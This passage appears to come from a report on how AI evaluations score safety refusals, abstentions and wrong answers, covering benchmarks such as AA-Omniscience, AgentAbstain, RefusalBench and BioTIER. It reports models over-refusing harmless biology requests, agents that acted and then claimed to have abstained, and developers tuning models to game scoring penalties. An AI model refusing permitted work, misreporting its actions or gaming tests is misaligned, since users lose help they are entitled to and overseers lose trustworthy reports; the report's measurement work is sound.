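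Safety refusals ended 130 of these runs, and 125 of those refusals came from two systems, Claude Fable 5.1 (69) and Claude Opus 5.5 (56). The provider labeled all 125 as biological risk. Both systems refused every medicine task and most of the chemistry and biology tasks, but few of the materials science tasks. Fable 5.1 has scores on 30 public tasks, 21 of them in materials science.

| Scores on the public tasks | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra, medium effort |
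|---|---|---|---|
| Run without a valid file scores −1 | −0.329 | −0.537 | 0.431 |
| Own completed tasks only | 0.491 (44 tasks) | 0.453 (30 tasks) | 0.431 (100 tasks) |
| Adjusted for the tasks completed | 0.478 | 0.421 | 0.431 |

By default, the grader gives −1 to a run that leaves no valid file, which put Fable 5.1 last and Opus 5.5 second to last. A refusal therefore scores the same as an exactly reversed ranking and worse than random guessing, which averages 0. If refusals had scored 0, the two means would have been roughly 0.14 and 0.22. The default also lowered scores for formatting mistakes. The model Doubao averaged −0.126 because the grader rejected 33 of its files for errors such as misnamed fields. Its average rose to 0.315 once the team had recovered the rankings from those files.

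Tu and colleagues therefore left refusals out of their main analysis and reported the number of completed tasks beside each mean. With 16 private tasks included, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 took the top two places, scoring 0.486 and 0.438 on the tasks they completed. The change from last to first comes entirely from the scoring rules and doesn't show how the systems would have ranked the experiments they refused.

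Only 28 tasks, 20 of them in materials science, were completed by all thirteen configurations. Leaving out two cautious systems raises the number of shared tasks to 94. The 28 tasks were also easier than average. The mean score, averaged over the thirteen configurations, was 0.396 on these tasks and 0.344 on all the tasks each configuration completed. The ranking on these 28 tasks is still informative, but the scores aren't comparable with the other scores. Opus 5.5 again came first, and the same six configurations led, though the team could detect no differences among those six.

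To use all the data, the team also fitted a model in which each score is the sum of a task effect and a system effect:

score of system c on task t = μ(t) + α(c) + error.

A system that completed mostly easy tasks gets an adjusted score below its raw mean, because the high values of μ explain part of its success. The adjustment moved Fable 5.1 from second place to fourth, behind GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and Opus 5, and did not otherwise change the order.

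Its main assumption is that a system's advantage is the same on every task, apart from chance. The paper's own analysis gives some reason to doubt this. In a subset of nine configurations and 86 tasks, 49% of the variation in scores came from particular systems doing well or badly on particular tasks, and only 20% from differences between repeated runs. Such differences may average out over many tasks, but not if a system is weak in the subjects it refuses. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.185 on the four biology tasks it completed. Four tasks are too few to show a weakness, but the score is little evidence that its lead extends to biology. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that no adjustment can show how a system would do in subjects it refused.

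The researchers checked whether the tasks Fable 5.1 refused were harder for the other systems. The other eleven configurations scored 0.049 lower on the tasks it refused than on those it completed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Kimi-K3.1-Pro produced no usable file on five tasks for reasons other than safety. The same check showed that the other configurations scored 0.178 higher on those five than on the rest, so dropping those tasks removed easy ones from Kimi's average and slightly understated its ability.

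Worst-case bounds would be too wide to be useful here. Fable 5.1's mean on the public tasks could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.84, while the adjusted means of all thirteen configurations lie between 0.227 and 0.478.

### When the experiment itself changes what a system declines

Evaluators also compare one system with itself, for example under two prompts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judge models give the same verdict when someone rewords the instruction. In one part of the study, the judge picks which of two passages about COVID-19 is more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of these calls and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of the same prompts.

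Measuring a judge's agreement with itself only on the items it answered under both wordings can hide an effect of the wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this selects items by an outcome of the experiment, because rewording can change whether the judge answers at all. Suppose a judge would keep its verdict on 80 of 100 items and switch on 20, but the second wording makes it decline exactly those 20. It agrees with itself on all 80 items it answered both times, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the wording has no effect.

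The same bias affects comparisons of Fable 5.1's scores on attempted tasks in Pi and Claude Code, because the harness affects which tasks the model attempts. Restricting the comparison to tasks attempted in both harnesses helps but doesn't fully remove the bias, because the harnesses still determine which tasks qualify. Comparing scores on all tasks avoids the bias, as long as the evaluator wants to measure the total effect of the harness, including its effect on refusals.

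Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated the results on the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges had answered under both wordings, and no estimate moved by more than 0.008. They also published worst-case bounds for Sonnet's agreement with itself, from 0.486 to 0.746, rather than a single number based on an assumption that nobody can check.

Of Sonnet's 1,000 calls as a judge, 249 were refusals and 168 were answers the software couldn't read. Counting both as format errors would give an error rate of 41.7%, but the true rate is 22.4% of the 751 calls it attempted.

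Missing results do far less harm when they are rare and evenly spread. *MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use written instructions for medical tasks, under four conditions ranging from no instructions to an explicit order to read and apply them. Missing answers and timeouts left 240 of the 11,088 runs without a valid score, and the team scored these as zero. The four conditions had 63, 55, 58 and 64 such runs out of 2,772 each.

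The main result was a gap of 43.94 points between agents that had to use the instructions and agents that could choose whether to use them. Counting every invalid run in the second group as correct would shrink the gap by only about two points, so Hua and colleagues could score these runs as failures without much risk. Evaluators can make the same check by counting the missing results in each condition before choosing how to score them.

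### Human experts who answer only in their own field

Developers often compare a model's score with that of human experts, who may see only questions in their field. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, covers practical problems in virus laboratories. It gave each virologist questions tailored to their areas of expertise, and the virologists averaged about 22%. The models answered the whole test. In effect, this compares a human score on attempted tasks with a model score on all tasks.

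*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes such a comparison with a similar test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Beam scored 61% on the full test, against an expert baseline of 31%. The report cautions that the expert figure comes from subsets of the test matched to each expert.

Tailoring probably raises the experts' scores above what they would get on the full test, since a specialist in one virus would presumably do worse on questions about another. A model that beats the tailored score would therefore probably beat a typical expert on the full test by a wider margin. The tailored score also roughly indicates what a panel of experts could achieve if each question went to the right specialist, which is the relevant comparison for a laboratory that employs several specialists.

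The mix of questions can still distort the comparison. If most of the recruited experts worked in a field with easy questions, the human average would be too high for the test as a whole. As with AI systems, the remedy is to score the model on each expert's own subset of questions. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which used this method, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. This is stronger evidence than the difference between two averages.

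Another option is to give every expert the same questions and let them decline. For *AstroAlertBench* (2026), five astronomers each classified the same 15 astronomical alerts and could answer "don't know". They got 23 of 75 classifications right and answered "don't know" eight times, so their accuracy was 30.7% with those eight counted as wrong and 34.3% with them excluded. A comparison between experts and a model should use the same rule for both, because a model that has to guess gets some questions right by luck.

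*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, recommends measuring people and models the same way where possible. It also requires evaluators to state how much time and what resources the human participants had. A poorly run human test can produce an artificially low baseline and make a model look more dangerous than it is. Sending experts questions far outside their field could do the same, so there is good reason to match questions to each expert's field, provided that the evaluator reports which questions each expert received.

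## Scoring a system that says it does not know

An astronomer who answers "don't know" in a test like *AstroAlertBench* gives up the chance to earn a point by guessing, and gains nothing if the evaluator counts the answer as wrong. An AI system that abstains has the same problem on any benchmark that ranks systems by accuracy, the usual name for the score on all tasks when the tasks are questions.

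Scoring abstentions as wrong answers can strongly favor guessing. Suppose a system can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, on a test with four options per question. It scores 60% if it abstains on the rest, but about 70% if it picks at random, since about ten of the 40 guesses will be right. The higher score reflects no additional knowledge, and the guessing also produces about 30 wrong answers.

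Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

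Kalai and colleagues conclude that such tests help hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist, because developers train models to do well on those tests. This is reasonable, but the paper supports it with an argument about incentives and doesn't include an experiment that trains models under a different scoring rule.

### Deriving the penalty

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. A system whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

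p − (1 − p)k

points from answering, which is more than zero when p > k/(1 + k). An evaluator who wants answers only above a confidence of t therefore sets

k = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

The table applies this to three imaginary systems that each receive 100 questions.

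| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | −60 |
| D | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| E | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 | −20 |

Systems C and D give the same number of right answers, so they tie on accuracy, but C gives four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty for wrong answers puts D ahead.

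D and E are harder to compare. E answers the 30 questions on which D abstains and gets ten of them right. E scores higher on accuracy and D scores higher under both penalties, while a penalty of 0.5 would give each of them 55 points. Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. E would be better for suggesting film titles that a user can check in seconds, and D for looking up drug doses.

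### From "not attempted" to a published index

School examiners have used such penalties for decades, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Language-model benchmarks adopted the idea gradually. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have a single indisputable answer. Its grader marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In their view, an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about.

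The third grade makes abstentions visible, but ranking systems still requires combining the three counts into one score. One of SimpleQA's measures is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of correct answers among all questions and the share among attempted questions. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, it equals 2C/(N + A). D scores about 71% and E 70%. Even fairly weak guesses raise the F-score on average, as long as their chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. D would gain from any guess with a better than about 35% chance of being right.

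*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed penalty, as the SimpleQA paper suggested. The benchmark, made for Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The system has no tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A Google model assigns each response one of four grades. When the question is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the system replies that it isn't certain, the response counts as not attempted.

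With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a unattempted questions, the three main measures are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a),

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The index gives each wrong answer a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which works out to an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model with 16% accuracy, ranked above it because it guessed less.

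Scores have since risen quickly. The table combines the launch results with figures from successive versions of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page that lists the leading systems. Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, and the remaining questions were answered partially correctly or not attempted. Most published figures are whole numbers, so the last two columns can be off by about a point.

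| System | Accuracy | Index | Wrong | Partial or unattempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of its time but ranked third on the index, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 33, because it tried to answer almost every question. Fable 5.2 now leads, with fewer wrong answers than any other system in the table. It was scored on a revised version of the benchmark, so the revision may explain part of the jump from 43 to 67.

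The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows how the penalty for wrong answers affects scores. Fable 5.1 apparently abstained less and gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions. Its accuracy is therefore about two points higher, but its index score is the same because, with a penalty of 1, the extra wrong answers cancel out the extra right ones. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 would lead by about four points, though rounding could account for most of that gap.

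The hallucination rate is easier to misread than the index. Its denominator leaves out correct answers, so a system can get a worse rate by learning something. Suppose a system gives 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones and abstains on 20 questions, for a rate of 20/40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions on which it abstained, its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, even though it gives no new wrong answers.

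This can affect the firm's overall ranking. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is presumably 100% minus the hallucination rate. If the hallucination rate keeps its original definition, replacing one of Fable 5.2's abstentions per 100 questions with a right answer would add 0.10 points to the overall index through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through the hallucination rate.

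### Is the penalty arbitrary, and can developers tune to it?

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the real harm it causes, and that setting such a penalty is impractical because harms differ between users and uses. They propose stating the threshold in the instructions for every question. The grading is then fair even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because the system is given the rule before it answers.

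Dropping the penalty is also a choice. Plain accuracy (t = 0) treats a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention, and few users of a medical or legal assistant would agree. If an evaluator publishes the counts of right, wrong and unattempted questions, readers can apply their own penalty.

Tuning is the more serious worry. A developer who knows that the penalty is 1 can train a model to abstain below 50% confidence and so raise its index without teaching it any new facts. A model that abstains on everything gets an index of 0, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have ranked fourth of 36 at launch. They reply that no real system came close, since the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest 65%. They also suggest a penalty of 0.5, under which a system that answers everything and is right half the time would score 25 and no longer tie with one that never answers. However,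 the smaller penalty would lower the confidence above which guessing raises the expected score from 50% to 33%.

The hallucination rate is easier to exploit by declining questions. The lowest rate on two versions of Artificial Analysis' page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can't have learned many facts and presumably declines most questions.

Varying the stated threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose, is a better defence against tuning. A system that follows the instructions should answer a question it is 80% sure of when t is 0.75 and abstain when t is 0.9. They call this "behavioral calibration", and an evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. Training a model to pass this test would no longer be cheating, because the model would have to learn the skill being tested. It might still guess freely in ordinary conversations, where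 nobody states a threshold, so the evaluator should include some questions without one.

### When a safety refusal counts as candour

All these measures assume that an unattempted question is one where the system recognised the limits of its knowledge. Suppose instead that a system gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and a classifier blocks the other 20. On the 80 questions that reached the model, every failure was a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate is 20/20 = 100%. If the grader files the blocks as abstentions, the rate becomes

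20/(20 + 20) = 50%.

Counting the 20 blocked questions as admissions of ignorance makes the system look fairly candid, although it never admitted ignorance. It also lowers the system's Omniscience Index from 50 on the 80 unblocked questions to 40 on all 100.

Common graders make the error of grouping admissions of ignorance with other outcomes, and they do so by design. Jackson and colleagues instructed their grading model to put refusals and empty responses in the same category as "does not know". The SimpleQA grader in *Cortex* (2026) does the same and adds answers too vague to contain a factual claim. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a question also counts as not attempted if the grader fails to produce a valid grade, so a technical fault in the test can be mistaken for the system admitting that it does not know.

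When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience, a fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions (9% of the total), so they didn't count as abstentions. Fable 5's index at launch was 40, and the previous record was 33. Opus 4.8 could therefore have scored at most 33 on its own, and if it did no better than usual on the blocked questions, it contributed less than three of Fable 5's 40 points.

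With the fallback off, the index would probably have fallen only a little, but the hallucination rate could have changed a lot. On the later figures in the table, Fable 5's rate is 22/35, or about 63%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on its 9% of the questions as the whole system did, and the grader had counted those questions as abstentions, the rate would have dropped to about 49%, with no change in how often Fable 5 itself admits ignorance.

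If evaluators label safety refusals separately, they can calculate the hallucination rate using only the questions that no rule or filter stopped the system from answering, and report how many questions they left out.

### Agents that should stop

When a chatbot answers a question it should have declined, it gives the user a false statement, but an agent that fails to abstain can take a wrong action, such as cancelling a flight. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether agents recognise when not to act. It builds on earlier work with questions, such as AbstentionBench (2025), a collection of about 35,000 unanswerable questions. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem of models answering these questions when they should have abstained.

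AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is doable. The other is identical except for a single change to the request, the tools or the environment that makes it wrong to go ahead. The change might remove a tool the agent needs or make two records disagree. To pass the second task, the agent has to refuse openly or ask for clarification. A language model judges the agent's final message. Where a task involves changing something, such as sending an email, software also checks that the agent didn't do it.

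The main measure, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability q passes a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task. Paired accuracy ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks it should do and 65.4% of those it should decline, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. On average, the models did much better at acting (80.6%) than at abstaining (59.1%), and a model that could do a task was no more likely to decline the altered version of it.

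The overall score combines eight kinds of altered task, only some of which concern a lack of competence as this report defines it. Others are underspecified requests, and two test caution about risky actions. The category closest to abstention, in which the agent lacks a necessary tool, was the easiest, with an average paired accuracy of 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.7%. The agents were much better at noticing a missing tool than at noticing conflicting evidence, which was the hardest category at 28%.

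The failures also differ in how much harm they do. On the tasks that called for abstention, the agents:

- abstained properly in 59.9% of runs;
- stopped without telling the user why in 17.8%;
- went ahead as if nothing were wrong in 19.7%;
- acted first and then claimed to have abstained in 2.6%.

A grader that checked only for forbidden actions would have passed many of the silent stops. A grader that read only the final message would have passed the agents that acted before declining. That is the worst failure, because the user believes nothing has happened. In one task, three models ordered a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

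### Sub-agents that explain why they can't do a task

In larger systems, another AI model may receive the abstention. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a business assistant at the e-commerce company Shopify in which a coordinating model passes each request to a smaller, specialised sub-agent. A bare "I can't" gives the coordinator little information, so the researchers trained sub-agents to return one of four reasons with a short explanation: the request is ambiguous, information is missing, the sub-agent lacks the capability, or the request belongs to a different sub-agent.

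In one example, a shop owner asks for male customers aged 30 to 50. The original sub-agent, which can't filter by sex or age, searches for customers labeled "male" and "30-50 years old". It finds none, and the assistant tells the owner that no such customers exist. The retrained sub-agent reports that the filters are unavailable, and the assistant offers to search by purchases or location instead.

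To make the training data, Xie and colleagues had four language models label real requests and kept an abstention label only when all four agreed on the reason. The set had 13,853 examples, 1,086 of them abstentions. Retraining on it raised the share of correct responses on 4,000 test requests from 68.5% to 78.9%. Listing the four reasons for abstaining in the prompt, without retraining, achieved only 70.5%.

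Almost all of the gain came from the sub-agent that builds customer lists, where abstaining was the right response to about 24% of requests. For the sub-agent that answers questions about sales figures, abstaining was right for fewer than 2% of requests, and the share of responses with the right meaning stayed at 75%. A benchmark without impossible or unsupported requests would therefore have shown almost no benefit.

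Human experts also judged 2,000 requests from June 2026 and rated 84% of the new system's sessions as successful, compared with 71.5% for the old one. When sub-agents abstained, they were right to do so 93% of the time, but they abstained in only 70% of the cases where they should have.

A sub-agent can abstain without the system declining the task. If the coordinator passes a misdirected request to the right sub-agent and the user gets an answer, the system has attempted the task. Evaluators should label the outcome by what the user receives and log abstentions inside the system separately.

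### Abstaining too often

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but it doesn't show whether an abstention was necessary. For that, the benchmark needs some questions that the system should answer and some that it should decline. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) introduced a pair of measures for this purpose, and the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), on a model built for Singapore's public sector, defines them as follows:

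prudence = correct abstentions / questions it should decline,

over-conservativeness = unnecessary abstentions / questions it should answer,

honesty = (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)/2.

A system that answers everything has a prudence of 0 and an over-conservativeness of 0, so its honesty score is 0.5. A system that declines everything also gets 0.5.

The two works use different standards for which questions a system should answer. *Alignment for Honesty* compares a model with itself before and after training, and counts an abstention as unnecessary if the earlier version could answer the question. The Phoenix team labels each question in advance as answerable or unanswerable, and the unanswerable ones are about things like live prices or private records. The before-and-after comparison measures whether training made a model abstain too often, but it can't be used on a hosted system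 whose previous version is no longer available.

Phoenix scored 0.736 for prudence and 0.869 for honesty. It tried to answer 26% of the questions it should have declined, but its honesty score was still high because it almost never declined an answerable one. (With a prudence of 0.736, honesty can't exceed 0.868, so one of the two figures is slightly off.) The two components are more useful than the combined score because the average can hide that a model declines too rarely or too often.

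*RefusalBench*, the document-based test with a specific code for each reason to decline, can show both faults. Muhamed and colleagues took questions that all the leading models they tested could answer, then damaged the question or documents in one of 176 ways, such as inserting a contradiction or removing a key fact. Each kind of damage comes in three strengths. A competent system should still answer at the lowest strength and decline with the right code at the other two.

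The models date from 2025 or earlier. With single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases in which it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. By the formula above, its honesty would be below 0.68. It gave the right reason in only 54.1% of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate of declining for the right reason, 73.0%, but this rate fell to 36.1% when the questions came with several documents.

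When the models chose the wrong reason, it was often "missing information", which made up a quarter of all their responses on the single-document test. An evaluator who sorts abstentions by the system's own explanation will therefore count many contradictions and ambiguous questions as missing information, and may conclude that the system needs more documents when the ones it has contradict each other.

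## Judging whether the safety refusals were right

A count of safety refusals, like a count of abstentions, doesn't show whether the system was right to decline. Suppose two systems each refuse 90 of 200 requests, but one refuses people who want help with a weapon and the other refuses students with homework about cells. To tell these systems apart, the evaluator has to decide whether a good system would refuse each request.

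### The two-by-two table and Youden's J

Once every request has a label, each result falls into one of four cells.

| | System refuses | System answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request it should refuse | Correct refusal | Missed refusal |
| Request it should answer | Over-refusal | Correct attempt |

"Answers" means only that the system makes a real attempt, which may still be wrong. Youden's J, a statistic that comes from medical testing, reduces the table to one number:

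J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

A system has a J of 1 if it refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, a J of 0 if it refuses both kinds at the same rate, and a negative J if it refuses harmless requests at a higher rate than harmful ones.

Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. System F refuses 90% of each group, so its J is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. System G refuses 85 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones, so its J is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. F refuses twice as many requests as G, but it does no better than refusing 90% of requests at random. The "honesty" score for abstentions equals (J + 1)/2, with abstentions in place of refusals, so it works the same way.

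J doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are. If one in 10,000 of System G's real requests is harmful, then in a million requests it will refuse 85 of the 100 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. Over 99% of its refusals will be mistakes, although its J is still 0.80.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an early benchmark that measures both errors by pairing harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. It lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to distinguish the best models. Statistical evidence also suggests that refusing often and recognising harm are different traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models, and "refusal strictness" was separate from "contextual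 harm".

### The same task with a riskier protein

The biology benchmark RefusalBench, which is unrelated to the document-based test of that name, varies the risk of a request while keeping the task the same. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three. In one bundle, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. Dual-use work could serve both good and harmful ends. Fixed rules assign each prompt's risk tier using public databases and government lists of dangerous organisms.

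In May 2026 the team ran every prompt five times on 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

Weidener and colleagues then calculated J, treating the dual-use prompts as the ones to refuse and the benign prompts as the ones to answer. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6, which behaved much like System F, refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts but also 91.5% of the benign ones, so its J was 0.038. Each tier has only 47 prompts, so Grok's lead of 0.11 over Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance.

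J can also fall when the refusal rate rises. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused all the dual-use prompts and about a third of the benign ones. Opus 4.7 also refused all the dual-use prompts, but it refused 77% of the benign ones, so J dropped from 0.67 to 0.23. Anyone looking only at the overall refusal rate, which rose from 75% to 91%, might have concluded that the new version was safer.

Partial answers are hard to place in the two-by-two table. Weidener and colleagues put nine of 18 models in a "hedge but help" group because they refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly answered 64%. Calculating J treats all of these as answers, whether they contain a full protocol with a warning or only some harmless background. The study didn't grade their content. Only about a third of the group's partial answers gave a safety-related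 reason, so many may just have been incomplete.

### What happens if the labels change

It is debatable whether a system should refuse the dual-use prompts. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the basis of an antidote, and Weidener and colleagues gave these prompts a legitimate research purpose. They therefore also wrote 15 clearly harmful prompts, which ask for help making something more dangerous and mention no medical or defensive use. With these, J can be calculated in other ways, and the last column below uses the paper's refusal rates to calculate it for someone who thinks a system should answer the dual-use prompts.

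| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly harmful refused | J, dual-use minus benign | J, clearly harmful minus benign | J, clearly harmful minus dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
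| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Grok looks far better than Gemini if a system should refuse dual-use prompts, and far worse if it should answer them. Statistics can't determine whether these prompts should be labeled as ones to refuse or ones to answer. The last column also somewhat overstates Gemini's advantage, because most of Gemini's dual-use answers were only partial.

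Readers need to check which version of J a source uses. The paper's main analysis compares dual-use with benign prompts, but the online table that Weidener and colleagues maintain compares clearly harmful with benign prompts. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the benign prompts, fewer than Opus 4.7 but more than Opus 4.6.

### Whether the filter or the model refused

Weidener and colleagues found that, after adjusting for task type and risk tier, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 78, because the study included only four Anthropic models. The team attributes the effect to the "access path", meaning everything between the user and the answer, including any filters, rather than to the model's weights (its trained parameters) alone.

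Their main evidence is that 2,218 of the 2,223 Anthropic refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy", which suggests a few standard refusal messages. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the software automatically gave that code to responses marked as filtered. The marks are better evidence of a filter, though Bricken and colleagues' account of Anthropic's API implies that some of the model's own refusals can look the same.

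The team also tried four other system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other models changed by 27 to 87 points. A separate filter might explain the small changes, since it would presumably react less than a model to a sentence saying that the user is a qualified researcher. But the Anthropic models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four system prompts, so their refusal rates could change only on the benign third of the prompts. On those, Sonnet 4.6's rate changed by 20 points, which averages to 6.7 over all the prompts.

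It is still safer to attribute the refusals to how the model was accessed, including the filters, than to its weights, because the study never tested the weights without the filters. If so, a customer with different access rights could see quite different refusal rates from the same model.

### BioTIER and the changes since July

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, make the correct response depend on who is asking. Their benchmark comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biosecurity. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers:

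| Tier | Prompts | Example of a subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens | No general user |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Measuring the amount of a pathogen in a sample | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology and general facts about risky topics | Everyone |

A system that refuses the first two tiers and answers the third has a J of 1 for the general public. For a verified researcher, the 149 refusals in the middle tier are mistakes. They make up about 51% of the 293 prompts that the system should answer for this user, so its J is 0.49.

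Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models against the public's version of the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the prompts it should have refused (96.4%), and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest (5.6%). Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, which gives it a J of about 0.73. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were close to the boundary of risk.

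J depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 has a J of 0.23 on RefusalBench but about 0.74 on BioTIER. It refused 77% of RefusalBench's benign prompts, which all concern computational work on proteins, but only 21% of BioTIER's, which are often short conceptual questions. The RefusalBench result is more relevant to a protein designer, and the BioTIER result to a biology student.

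BioTIER's judges also count a response as a refusal if it gives generic information in place of what the user wanted, so a model that doesn't know the answer can be scored as if it had refused for safety reasons. The effect is probably small, because many of the older and weaker models had some of the lowest refusal scores.

When the team reran four models in July, three had changed substantially since May. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the prompts it should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Almost all of Gemini's refusals now came from the API, and none had before, so Google had probably added a filter.

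SecureBio has repeated the test regularly since October. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November. It refused about 99% of the other prompts on both dates, so its J rose from roughly 0.36 to 0.56. SecureBio attributes the rise to the API blocking fewer prompts. Even then, Opus 5.5 answered a smaller share of the harmless prompts than any of the 52 models in the original study.

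Because of such changes, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes any score taken with classifiers switched on as a moving target. An evaluator comparing two systems should test them within a few days of each other.

### Fable 5's retuned classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to reduce over-refusal, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. It first spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked its own and outside experts to comment.

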